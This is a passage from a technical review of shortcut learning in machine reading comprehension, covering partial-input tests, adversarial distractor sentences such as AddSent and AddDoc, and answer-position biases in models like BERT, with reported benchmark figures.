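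The researchers also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. These are the questions in which one paragraph leads to the other.

| What the question requires, given its ten paragraphs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are too weak | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is enough | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% |
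| Unclear or wrong reference answer | 4% |

The bonobo question belongs in the second row. An example for the third row asks who founded the company Kaiser Ventures, and adds that the founder was an American industrialist known as the father of modern shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so a reader can ignore that description.

The 27% is far below Yang and colleagues' 92.0%, partly because Min and colleagues took the distractors into account. A question worded as two steps can be answered in one when the other paragraphs contain no competing answer.

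The single-paragraph model did worse on comparison questions. When a question asked which of two people was born first, or required a similar numerical comparison, the model was close to chance, with an F1 of 54.46, because answering requires both values.

Stronger distractors do not fully remove the shortcuts. Min and colleagues took 50 candidate paragraphs for each question and kept the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell to 46.84, which shows that it had depended on weak distractors. After training on questions with distractors chosen in the same way, its F1 rose to 60.10, so the new distractors still left it enough clues to work with. Adding many more paragraphs did not solve the problem either, as the model still scored 53.12 with 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two needed ones.

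In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) had their networks score each sentence separately. The networks only had to find a sentence that contains the answer, which is easier than giving the answer itself.

| Answer sentence found (%) | Random choice | Best single-sentence network |
|---|---|---|
| WikiHop | 6.5 | 66.1 |
| HotpotQA | 5.4 | 57.2 |
| SQuAD | 22.1 | 88.0 |

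One of their examples shows how the proximity heuristic can answer a multi-hop question. The question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. One sentence links the family to the Oberoi Group, and another reads "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi." A reader should need the first sentence to know that this is the right company. But the second shares "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question and names only one city, so a model can pick "Delhi" from its closeness to those words without using the first sentence.

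Chen and Durrett also removed the passage. On WikiHop, which supplies a list of candidates, a network given only the question and the candidates scored 59.7%, while three published systems that used the passages scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. They then turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random names from the paragraphs to each correct answer. Their network scored 68.0% without any passage, and two networks with the passages scored 68.8% and 70.0%. Random wrong options are easy to rule out by type, so more carefully chosen ones would probably have lowered the 68.0%. Still, the same questions became much easier to answer without the passage once the candidates were listed.

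### Disconnected reasoning

A single-paragraph model can show that HotpotQA questions are answerable without combining paragraphs, but not how a model that can combine them gets its answers. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test for disconnected reasoning that works on any model in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* They define disconnected reasoning as finding an answer by looking at parts of the evidence separately, with no information passing between them.

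For a question with two supporting paragraphs, f₁ and f₂, the test works as follows:

1. Run the model on all the paragraphs except f₁, and record its answer and its confidence.
2. Do the same with all the paragraphs except f₂.
3. Keep the answer with the higher confidence and score it against the reference answer.
4. Credit the model with the lower of this score and its normal score on the question.

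Neither run contains both facts, so a correct answer in step 3 cannot come from combining them. Step 4 limits the score to points the model also earns on the normal question. The average over all questions is the part of the model's F1 that it can get by disconnected reasoning. With n supporting facts, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide them into two groups, and the test uses the division on which the model does best.

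On the bonobo question, a model given everything except the paragraph on the reserve can still answer "pygmy chimpanzee" with confidence. Without the paragraph on the bonobo, it has no good candidate and should be less confident. The more confident answer is then the correct one, so the question counts as solvable by disconnected reasoning.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a language model that could read all ten paragraphs at once. Of its 71.9 points of F1 on HotpotQA, only 17.5 depended on having both facts together. An older, much simpler network had about as many such points, so nearly all of XLNet's advantage came from questions it could answer without connecting the two facts. As a control, the researchers trained an XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. It scored almost the same on the test as on the normal questions, as expected for a model that cannot connect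 facts across paragraphs.

They also used the idea to make HotpotQA harder. Each question now comes in three versions. Two lack a supporting paragraph, and the third lacks an irrelevant one to keep the lengths equal. The model has to identify which version contains enough information, and its answer counts only if it classifies all three correctly. A model trained specifically to use disconnected reasoning reached an F1 of 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new ones. The new questions are a clear improvement, but 40.7 is still high for a method that never connects two facts. Several of the same researchers later built a dataset, MuSiQue, to address this problem.

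### Answering from the options alone

Researchers still test current language models by deleting part of the input, such as whole classes of words or, in multiple-choice tests, the entire question. A high score from the options alone used to count as proof that a test was flawed. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchMarker* that whether it shows a flaw depends on how the model chose its answers.

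In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the missing question is probably about recycling, and answer that question. Balepur and colleagues count only the drink rule as a shortcut, because a model that reconstructs the question is answering more or less the same question as the one on the test.

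One test checks whether models that answer correctly without seeing the question have worked it out from the answer options or used a shortcut. Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were given the options without the question. Each model chose an answer, explained its steps, and then guessed the question. Another model judged whether the guess had the same meaning as the real question. A result counts as a shortcut when the models choose the correct answer but guess the wrong question.

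On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. The share of shortcuts was 23% for SocialIQA, which tests everyday social knowledge, and 31% for HellaSwag, which asks how a short description continues. When the researchers removed the shortcut items from all 12 benchmarks they examined, the ranking of ten language models stayed the same.

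The low figure for TruthfulQA is uncertain because a model that remembers an item could reproduce the question from memory, and the method would then treat recall as harmless reasoning. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the benchmark's items on the internet. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 82% of a validation set, but always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%, so small differences between benchmarks mean little. The stable ranking also doesn't show that the scores are valid, since a clue that helps every model equally raises all the scores without changing their order.

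### Unnatural inputs, background knowledge and changed methods

Removing part of the input often produces text that nobody would write, such as a question that consists only of the word "When". A model may fail on such text because it is strange, even if the dataset contains many clues. This may have happened in the question-only test on SQuAD, where the F1 was only 4.0. The random text contained the right answer along with the answers to other questions, so matching the answer type should have found some of the dates and names.

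Training on the reduced items lets a model adapt to them, but it also produces a different model from the one under study. As a compromise, Trivedi and colleagues trained their existing models a little further, on 1% or 5% of the reduced items. The results hardly changed, so the unfamiliarity of the reduced items was probably not a major factor. Removing whole paragraphs also helps, because the remaining text still reads normally. In a continuous story, a missing sentence can leave a "she" or "then" with nothing to refer to, so Trivedi and colleagues suggest replacing facts in such texts instead of deleting them.

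Background knowledge also complicates the interpretation, because a model that learned the bonobo's former name in training can answer correctly without the paragraph that gives it. Trivedi and colleagues concede that their test unfairly penalises a model that connects the facts but supplies one of them from memory. Their three-version test reduces the problem because the model has to detect that a paragraph is missing, regardless of what it learned about bonobos in training. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) suggests measuring the use of world knowledge separately from partial comprehension. A question that a model can answer with no text depends on world knowledge, while one that it can answer from the opening sentence needs only partial comprehension. Both are a problem for the makers of a reading test, since neither kind of question requires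 the whole text. The distinction matters more for judging the model, because recalling a fact is a real ability, unlike exploiting a badly chosen list of options.

The most serious limit of these tests is that a model may use a different method when it has the full input. Srikanth and Rudinger point out that removing the context forces a model to use whatever clues remain. It may ignore those clues when it has better evidence. In Min and colleagues' test of human readers, people answered 200 bridge questions with an F1 of 87.37 when they had all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.06 without one of the two needed paragraphs. The second group made sensible guesses about what was missing, so their score is not evidence that people cannot connect two paragraphs. XLNet may have guessed in the same way. It could score its 54.4 points of disconnected reasoning without joining facts, but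 it may still have joined them on some of those questions when it had the full input.

This objection doesn't change the conclusion about the dataset. If readers can score 82.06 without one of the paragraphs, a high score on these questions is poor evidence of multi-hop reasoning, for people or models. Models given the full input seem to vary in whether they still rely on the clues. Srikanth and Rudinger found that RoBERTa mostly used the full input on sentence pairs. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models may still rely on the clues, depending on the task and the data.

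Researchers have to leave the input complete and change the clue to find out what a particular model does. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with models that judge where another AI system made a mistake. It moves one clue in the record but not the mistake, so any change in the model's answer must come from the clue.

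## Tests that add a misleading sentence

Researchers can also add a distractor sentence to the passage. The true answer and all the evidence for it stay in place, so a careful reader should answer as before. A model that uses the proximity heuristic should change its answer if the distractor repeats the question's words and puts a wrong answer of the right type beside them.

One SQuAD question asks "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" According to the passage, two of Tesla's uncles raised money that January to help him leave Gospić for Prague. "Prague" comes 12 words after "Tesla's", and the word "city" does not occur in the passage. Jia and Liang give an example of a similar but irrelevant sentence: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." In this sentence, "city" is two words before "Chicago", and "in" comes directly after it. A reader would notice that the person and the year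 are wrong, but a model that looks for a city near the question's words would choose Chicago.

### How AddSent works

Jia and Liang's procedure, AddSent, produces such sentences in four steps:

1. A program changes the question's key words so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with others that occur in similar contexts. In the example, "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881".
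2. The program chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The researchers defined 26 types and picked one fake answer for each, such as "Chicago" for places and "Jeff Dean" for people.
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Five online workers each correct the statement. Three others remove any versions that are ungrammatical or conflict with the right answer.

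The program tries each approved sentence at the end of the passage and keeps the one that makes the model give its worst answer. A milder version, AddOneSent, picks an approved sentence at random without running the model.

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions, and online workers answered the same kinds of items.

| Average F1 | Original passage | AddOneSent | AddSent |
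|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

AddSent understates how well people do because it counts the worst result from up to five versions of each item. Different people answered each version, so an ordinary mistake by any of them lowers the score. AddOneSent avoids this problem, and people's scores on it fell by only 3.4 points.

Models and people also made different errors. When four of the models got a question wrong that they had answered correctly before the sentence was added, they took their answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

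A harsher variant, AddAny, does not require the added text to make sense. It starts with ten random common words and repeatedly replaces them with other common words or words from the question, to find the string that lowers the model's expected F1 the most. The average F1 of the four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7.

### When models withstand the added sentence

Jia and Liang compared the questions where models kept the right answer with those where they switched to a wrong one. The figures below are for an ensemble of BiDAF models, a group of networks that share the BiDAF design and answer jointly.

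| Share of questions | Answer stayed right | Answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passage repeats four consecutive words of the question | 41.5% | 21.0% |
| Question has at most eight words | 32.7% | 11.8% |

We would expect both patterns from a model that matches words. If the original passage repeats a phrase from the question, the true answer also has strong matches, which compete with the distractor's. If the question is short, changing one word may remove most of the distractor's resemblance to it. A model can therefore withstand AddSent without checking who did what, because the true answer is still the better match.

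*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in another network. The researchers estimated how much each word of a question contributed to the network's answer, then examined 1,000 AddSent items that the network had answered correctly without the added sentence. The added sentence failed to mislead the network 63% of the time when it lacked a noun or adjective that the network relied on, compared with 40% for the other items. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", a sentence about the mayor of Bracco did not mislead the network, but one about the mayor of Melfi did.

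### Odd text or matching words?

The added sentences are often strange. One question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The BiDAF ensemble changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. Critics can object that a network trained on ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs might fail on any text this odd, whether or not it uses the proximity heuristic.

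One of Jia and Liang's results supports the objection. In a version of AddAny that used only common words and did not deliberately include the question's words, the average F1 of the four models still fell to 46.1. But the program had searched for strings that would make each particular model fail, and strings found this way did not transfer well to other models. AddAny strings made for one network design left the other with an F1 between 49 and 61. AddSent sentences chosen in the same way left it between 33 and 40, so they seem to exploit a weakness that the designs share.

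General fragility also does not explain why an attack's success depends on which question words the added sentence repeats. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) provides further evidence against that explanation. Training BERT to tolerate small disturbances in the numbers that represent its input improved its ordinary scores but gave it little extra protection against AddSent.

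Word matching therefore explains most AddSent errors better than the strangeness of the added sentences does. A cleaner test would add equally strange sentences that share no words with the question and are chosen without using the model's output.

Even that would not isolate the effect of word distance. Shinoda and colleagues cite Jia and Liang for the claim that models favour answers close to words that also appear in the question. But an AddSent sentence also copies much of the question's structure, so a model that picks the sentence most similar to the question and takes a name from it would make the same errors without measuring distance within the sentence.

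### Learning to spot the distractor

Training on distractors helped a model much less when the distractors in the test took a different form. Jia and Liang trained a BiDAF network on SQuAD plus uncorrected AddSent items, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the test by putting the distractor at the start of the passage and using a different set of fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" for people. The retrained network scored 39.2 on this version, and the original network scored 34.3. The retrained network had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the familiar fake answers.

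Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, saw a related effect when they fine-tuned a trained BiDAF network on distractor items. Just 400 items were enough to close more than 60% of the gap between its ordinary and AddSent scores, but its score on normal SQuAD questions fell by about 7%. We would expect this if the network had learned to avoid choosing answers from the last sentence, which sometimes contains the correct answer in a normal passage.

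Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested whether more varied distractors would prevent this. They inserted the misleading sentence at a random point and drew each fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the same type. Examples with a distractor made up 20% of the training data. The table gives F1 for a stronger network based on BiDAF.

| Training data | Normal SQuAD | Distractor at end | Distractor at start | Random place | At start, new fake answers |
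|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent items | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With varied items | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Placement mattered more than the choice of fake answers. A network trained with distractors only at the start scored 79.81 when the test distractor was also at the start and 60.22 when it was at the end. A network trained with randomly placed distractors but the old fixed fake answers lost only about four points when the test used new fake answers.

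After varied training, the network could no longer succeed by ignoring one position or a short list of names. It may have learned to compare the names and dates in a sentence with those in the question, as a careful reader does. But all the distractors were still altered copies of the question, so we cannot tell from these results how the network would handle other kinds of misleading sentences.

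### False documents in HotpotQA

On a multi-hop question, a distractor can target a step that the model skips. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, examined 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA and found that 26 had a shortcut that skipped the first step. One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. One document names the company, Tata Consultancy Services, and another gives its headquarters as Mumbai. No other document mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" without knowing where Warrier worked.

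Jiang and Bansal's procedure, AddDoc, copies the second document, changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replaces the company's name with a random title from another article. The copy describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, headquartered in Delhi. A search for a headquarters now finds two cities, and only the first document shows which company is relevant. The researchers checked 50 altered questions and found none in which the false document contradicted the right answer.

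They added four false documents for each document that contained the answer, and removed irrelevant documents to keep the total the same. The table shows exact-match scores for a network used by Yang and colleagues, in its basic form and with extra training to mark the sentences that support the answer.

| Network and training data | Original questions | With false documents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, original data | 42.32 | 26.67 |
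| Basic, false documents included | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Marks supporting sentences, original data | 43.12 | 34.00 |
| Marks supporting sentences, false documents included | 45.12 | 44.65 |

The basic network's drop of almost 16 points understates the effect, because the researchers left the comparison questions, about a fifth of the total, unchanged. In 96.3% of the cases where the network's answer changed from right to wrong, the new answer included text from a false document. The network was more resistant when it also had to mark the supporting sentences, even without retraining, probably because it then had to find the first fact as well as the answer.

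Retraining almost closed the gap for the network that marked supporting sentences. The network may have learned to connect the two facts, or it may have learned only to recognise false documents. One clue to a false document would be a random title, like "Valencia Street Circuit", that appeared nowhere else in the ten documents. Jiang and Bansal therefore also included the real article with that title.

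Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, object that AddDoc's false documents are isolated from the other paragraphs. The extra article only partly addresses this objection, because an article about a racing circuit has no connection with Warrier either. When they tested three language models from the Llama-2 and Mixtral families with AddDoc, the scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

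They then wrote distractors that form a complete but false chain of reasoning. One question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. In one false paragraph, the team plays its playoff games in the Maple Leaf Arena, and according to another, that arena holds 4,500 spectators. With such paragraphs, F1 fell from 67.7 to 53.2 for the largest Llama-2 model and from 77.2 to 52.7 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 lost 14 points in the hardest version.

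A model that answers "4,500" may have joined two facts but overlooked the difference between home and playoff games, which is a different reading error from skipping a step. The false chain also explains only part of the drop. The Llama-2 model lost 15.6 points when the false paragraphs connected, and still lost 12.8 when they came from different chains and did not connect.

Distractors remain a problem for newer systems. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that adversarial passages reduced accuracy on medical questions from 35.09% to 24.56%. Much as Wang and Bansal did, *Lost in the Noise* (2026) proposes training on varied distractors, ranging from random documents to text that is hard to tell from relevant text.

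### Questions written against a live model

Another way to avoid strange sentences is to leave the passage alone and change the question. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to write questions that a model could not answer, producing a collection known as AdversarialQA. A worker read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model then answered the same question. If its F1 against the worker's answer was above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker tried again. The instructions advised workers not to reuse words from the paragraph.

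The researchers did this with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions against each. For the development and test sets, they kept a question only if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of a sample of SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of questions written against BiDAF.

Questions written to defeat a live model are natural, but it is harder to tell why a model gets one wrong than with AddSent, where the added sentence is the only change. The question may share few words with the passage, require background knowledge or simply be harder. People also found these questions harder, with an F1 of 78.5 on those written against BiDAF and 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa.

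Some questions exploited quirks of a single trained network. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with different random starting conditions. The original BERT had an exact match of zero on the questions written to defeat it, as the procedure guaranteed, but retrained copies averaged 19.7%. A model's score of zero on the questions written against it therefore makes its design look weaker than it is.

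Training on such questions improved scores on questions written to fool stronger models. RoBERTa's F1 on questions written to fool it was 22.1 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, and 39.9 after training on the same number written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a live model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but worse on a varied collection of tests from other sources.

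## Comparing questions on which distance helps with questions on which it does not

Most datasets contain some questions whose answers appear close to words from the question and others whose answers are far away. Researchers can therefore look for the proximity heuristic without changing the data, by sorting the questions by distance and comparing a model's scores on the groups. If the groups are otherwise equally hard, a careful reader should do about equally well on both, while a model that relies on proximity should do worse when the answer is far away.

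### Scores at each distance

Shinoda and colleagues sort questions by the relative position of the answer, d, which is the offset of the nearest overlap word from the answer. The offset is negative when that word comes before the answer, positive when it comes after, and 0 when it is inside the answer.

For example, the sentence "Clara learned the violin with Ann" answers the question "Which instrument did Clara play?" The only overlap word is "Clara", three words before the answer, "violin", so d is −3. The same sentence and answer fit the question "What did Clara study with Ann?", but "with" and "Ann" now also overlap, at offsets of 1 and 2, so d is 1. When two offsets tie for closest, such as −2 and 2, d has no single value, and Shinoda and colleagues leave the question out.

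BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, was trained on SQuAD. Its F1 was between 90 and 93 on questions where the nearest overlap word was one or two words from the answer, and about 82 where it was three or more words away.

We would expect this gap from a model that relies on word proximity, but it may also arise because questions whose answers are far from any question word are harder for any reader. Such answers are often in long sentences or in sentences that paraphrase the question.

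### Training on some positions only

To tell these explanations apart, Shinoda and colleagues changed the training data and kept the test questions the same. They made four smaller training sets, each containing only questions with certain relative positions, and trained a new copy of BERT-base on each. The table shows F1 on the SQuAD development questions. Bold figures mark positions that occurred in training.

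| Training questions | d ≤ −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | d ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | **82.19** | **90.82** | **90.25** | **86.47** | **92.49** | **90.14** | **81.43** |
| Only d ≤ −1 (33,256) | **78.17** | **88.34** | **88.38** | 67.82 | 71.62 | 77.22 | 69.54 |
| Only d ≥ 1 (25,191) | 68.03 | 74.63 | 74.08 | 63.21 | **90.28** | **89.44** | **75.42** |
| Only d = −1 or 1 (30,003) | 65.62 | 77.69 | **88.70** | 69.96 | **90.88** | 80.84 | 66.42 |
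| Only d = 0 (21,266) | 60.75 | 67.94 | 73.11 | **82.85** | 67.72 | 64.74 | 52.88 |

When every training answer came after its nearest overlap word, F1 on questions with d = 1 fell from 92.49 to 71.62. The model trained only on d ≥ 1 scored 90.28 on the same questions, so they are not hard in themselves. At d = −1, the first model scored higher, with 88.38 against 74.08 for the second. A difference in difficulty would affect both models in the same direction, so it cannot explain this reversal.

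The comparison model trained on all of SQuAD, so the 21-point drop combines the effect of missing positions with the effect of having less data. The amount of data seems to matter much less, since the model trained on d ≤ −1 lost only about two points at d = −1 and d = −2, positions it had seen in training. The model trained on d ≥ 1 also did much better at d = 1 than the one trained on d ≤ −1, despite having fewer examples. But without a control model trained on a random sample of the same size, we cannot say exactly how many of the 21 points come from position.

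The filter may also have changed the mix of questions. When a question asks "in what year", the word "in" often comes directly before the answer, so a set with only negative positions may contain a larger share of these questions.

A model that only looked to the right of overlap words would score far below 71.62, because it would miss nearly all of these answers. BERT had learned to favor answers in certain places, but it could often find them elsewhere.

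### Answers that are always in the first sentence

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) had already run the missing control in *Look at the First Sentence*, but on a related shortcut that uses the answer's position in the passage instead of its distance from the question's words. Shinoda and colleagues found that models learn the position shortcut more readily than they learn to match words or answer types.

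The answer is in the first sentence of the passage for 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions. Ko and colleagues trained three models twice, once on only these questions and once on a random sample of the same size. One model, XLNet, represents the positions of words relative to one another. The table shows F1 on all the development questions.

| Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
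| All 87,599 | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| 28,263 with the answer in the first sentence | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same 28,263, with sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

BERT lost under 4 points from having less data and another 48 from having every answer in the same place. The filtered sets in *Look to the Right* were of similar size, so it is reasonable to guess that size lowered scores by about 4 points there too.

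The last row also addresses the concern that a filtered set contains the wrong kinds of question. Shuffling the sentences keeps the questions and answers but breaks the link between the answer and the start of the passage. BERT's score then recovered to 81.90, so these questions were good enough to learn from.

BERT followed this shortcut much more closely than the models in the other experiment followed relative position. After training on first-sentence answers, it scored 85.81 on development questions of the same kind and 12.12 on the rest. After training on the full SQuAD training set, it scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the others. A third of the answers in the full set were in the first sentence, and the other two thirds were apparently enough to stop BERT from relying on the first sentence. The gap of 8 to 10 points between near and distant answers, however, appears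 even after training on the full set.

In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) repeated the design with equal amounts of data in every condition. They studied retrievers, models that find documents relevant to a query. They used a language model to write queries about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles, then trained eight models on about 41,000 examples from one part or from an even mixture of all three. The spread of document lengths was the same in every condition.

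All eight models favoured the part of the document that their training queries had asked about. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right document ranks higher. On queries about roughly the first 100 characters of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. On queries about late parts of long passages, it scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on ends. With the even mixture, the gap between the best and worst positions, as a share of the best position's score, was 57% to 87% smaller than with the worst one-sided training set.

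The preference can raise a benchmark score. In HotpotQA, the relevant text is mostly near the start of the document, and the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.338 on this benchmark, compared with 0.284 for those trained on the even mixture. Finding a document is a different task from extracting an answer, but the result supports the same conclusion about training data, without the size confound.

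### Measuring reliance in published models

Retraining a model on filtered data shows what it can learn, but people also want to know how much an existing model relies on distance. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, devised a measure for this that needs only the model's answers. It works as follows:

1. A program computes the distance between the answer and the nearest question word for each of SQuAD's 10,570 validation questions.
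2. It divides the questions into a near group, where the shortcut should work, and a far group, where it should fail. The researchers set the limit at seven words, which gave the largest difference in BERT's scores and put 1,651 questions in the far group.
3. It computes the model's accuracy on each group, using exact match, and takes the difference.

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports the result as a relative drop. If a model gets 90% of the near questions right and 72% of the far ones, the relative drop is the 18-point difference divided by 90, or 20%.

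Both studies allow for chance by drawing 800 questions at random from each group, 100 times. They then compare a score near the bottom of the better group's range with one near the top of the worse group's. In the example, these might be 88% and 75%, which would reduce the relative drop to about 15%. The published figures are therefore low estimates of the drop.

The far group includes some questions that the shortcut still answers correctly, so it is not quite a set of anti-shortcut examples. Suppose a question asks for a river, and the passage names only one, 12 words from the nearest question word. This question is in the far group, but a model that picks the nearest river still gets it right. Such questions make the measured drop smaller than it would be on a set where the nearest candidate is always wrong.

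The measure could also be too high if distant answers are harder to find. Mikula and colleagues checked this by applying the same measure to the human answers in SQuAD, which has several people's answers to each validation question. People's scores dropped considerably only when the researchers grouped questions by the length of the answer, probably because it is harder to agree on where a long answer starts and ends. Distance made little difference to people's scores, so difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the drop in models' scores.

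Štefánik and colleagues applied the measure to ten models trained on SQuAD, five of them popular public downloads. BERT-base had the largest relative drop in score on distant answers, at 11.57%. The drop was 7.74% for RoBERTa-base and 5.11% for RoBERTa-Large. It was smallest, at 4.13%, for T5-Large, which writes out its answer instead of marking words in the passage. All ten models did worse on distant answers but still got most of them right, so they cannot have depended on nearness alone.

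### Tests from other sources

Researchers often use an out-of-distribution test to check whether a model has learned a general method. Štefánik and colleagues asked whether such tests identify the models that rely on shortcuts. They ranked the ten models by their scores on each of six datasets, ranked them again by their reliance on distance, and compared the rankings.

The comparison uses Kendall's rank correlation. Ten models make 45 pairs, and for each pair the two rankings either agree or disagree on which model is better. The correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, with a small adjustment for ties. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

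| Dataset used to rank the models | Correlation with the ranking by distance |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 0.82 |
| SQuAD validation questions | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 |
| NewsQA | 0.72 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.29 |
| SearchQA | 0.13 |

The ranking on TriviaQA matches the distance ranking on 40 of the 45 pairs. The ranking on NaturalQuestions, which consists of questions people typed into Google, matches on only 29. The ranking on SearchQA, whose passages come from a search engine, matches on 25, differs on 19 and has one tie. A model's SearchQA score is therefore almost useless for judging how much the model relies on distance.

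Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting is part of the reason. SearchQA passages contain markers between search results, and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so a score may depend largely on how well a model handles this formatting.

With only ten models, small differences in the table mean little. A high correlation also does not show that a dataset detects the shortcut, since a stronger model may make fewer mistakes of every kind. This would explain why the ordinary SQuAD score, which comes from the same source as the training data, does as well as any of the others. A low correlation can also mislead, since T5-Large had both the best score on NaturalQuestions and the smallest drop for distance.

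Testing a model on data from another source can fail to reveal a shortcut because the shortcut works there as well. Shinoda and colleagues found that relative positions cluster around zero in NewsQA, TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, as they do in SQuAD. A model that learned on one of these datasets to choose answers near the question's words would often be right on the others.

To see which shortcuts models learn from the other datasets, Štefánik and colleagues trained the larger version of RoBERTa on each one and measured its relative drop on SQuAD. The figures are averages over several shortcuts, including distance.

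| Training data | Average relative drop (%) |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 3.09 |
| SQuAD | 3.17 |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.22 |
| TriviaQA | 15.28 |
| SearchQA | 16.21 |

The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on shortcuts about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD. Although TriviaQA was one of the better datasets for ranking models by their reliance on distance, it was therefore one of the worst for training them. The researchers looked at dataset size, passage length and format, but found no property that explained the effect on training.

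Part of the fivefold difference may come from measuring the drop as a percentage of each model's score. A model trained on trivia probably does worse on SQuAD overall, so the same drop in points would be a larger percentage of its score. For example, a 9-point drop is 10% of 90 but 18% of 50. The model's score would have to be very low for this to explain the whole difference.

### Training with a model that knows only positions

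If a shortcut is known in advance, researchers can try to stop a model from learning it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, do this with a second model built to use only the shortcut. They train this model first, then hold it fixed while they train the main model in combination with it. They test the main model alone.

For relative position, Shinoda and colleagues built a position-only model. Instead of the passage, it receives a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each passage word that also occurs in the question. This input doesn't identify the words, so the model can only learn how far answers tend to be from the words shared with the question.

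During training, the two models' predictions are combined in a product of experts:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's probability that a given word in the passage starts the answer, and b is the position-only model's probability for the same word. The formula multiplies p and b for each word and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. A second calculation does the same for the end of the answer. Training adjusts the main model to make the combined prediction p̂ correct.

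Suppose there are two candidates, one near the question's words and one far away. The position-only model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the main model gives each 0.5, so the combined probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the near candidate is correct, the combined prediction is already good, and training does little to make the main model prefer that candidate. If the far candidate is correct, the main model has to give it 0.9 just to raise its combined probability to 0.5. The main model therefore learns most from questions that the position-only model gets wrong, and has to use evidence other than position to answer them.

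The mathematical justification assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the evidence are independent once the correct answer is known. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding an artificial clue to sentence pairs with three possible labels, along with a second mark showing when the clue was unreliable. In those cases, a neutral model would have given the label the clue suggested a probability of about 33%. The model trained with the plain product gave it 22.5%, because it had learned to cancel out the limited model's prediction.

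Their remedy, called learned-mixin, adds a weight g that the main model computes for each question:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g log b)

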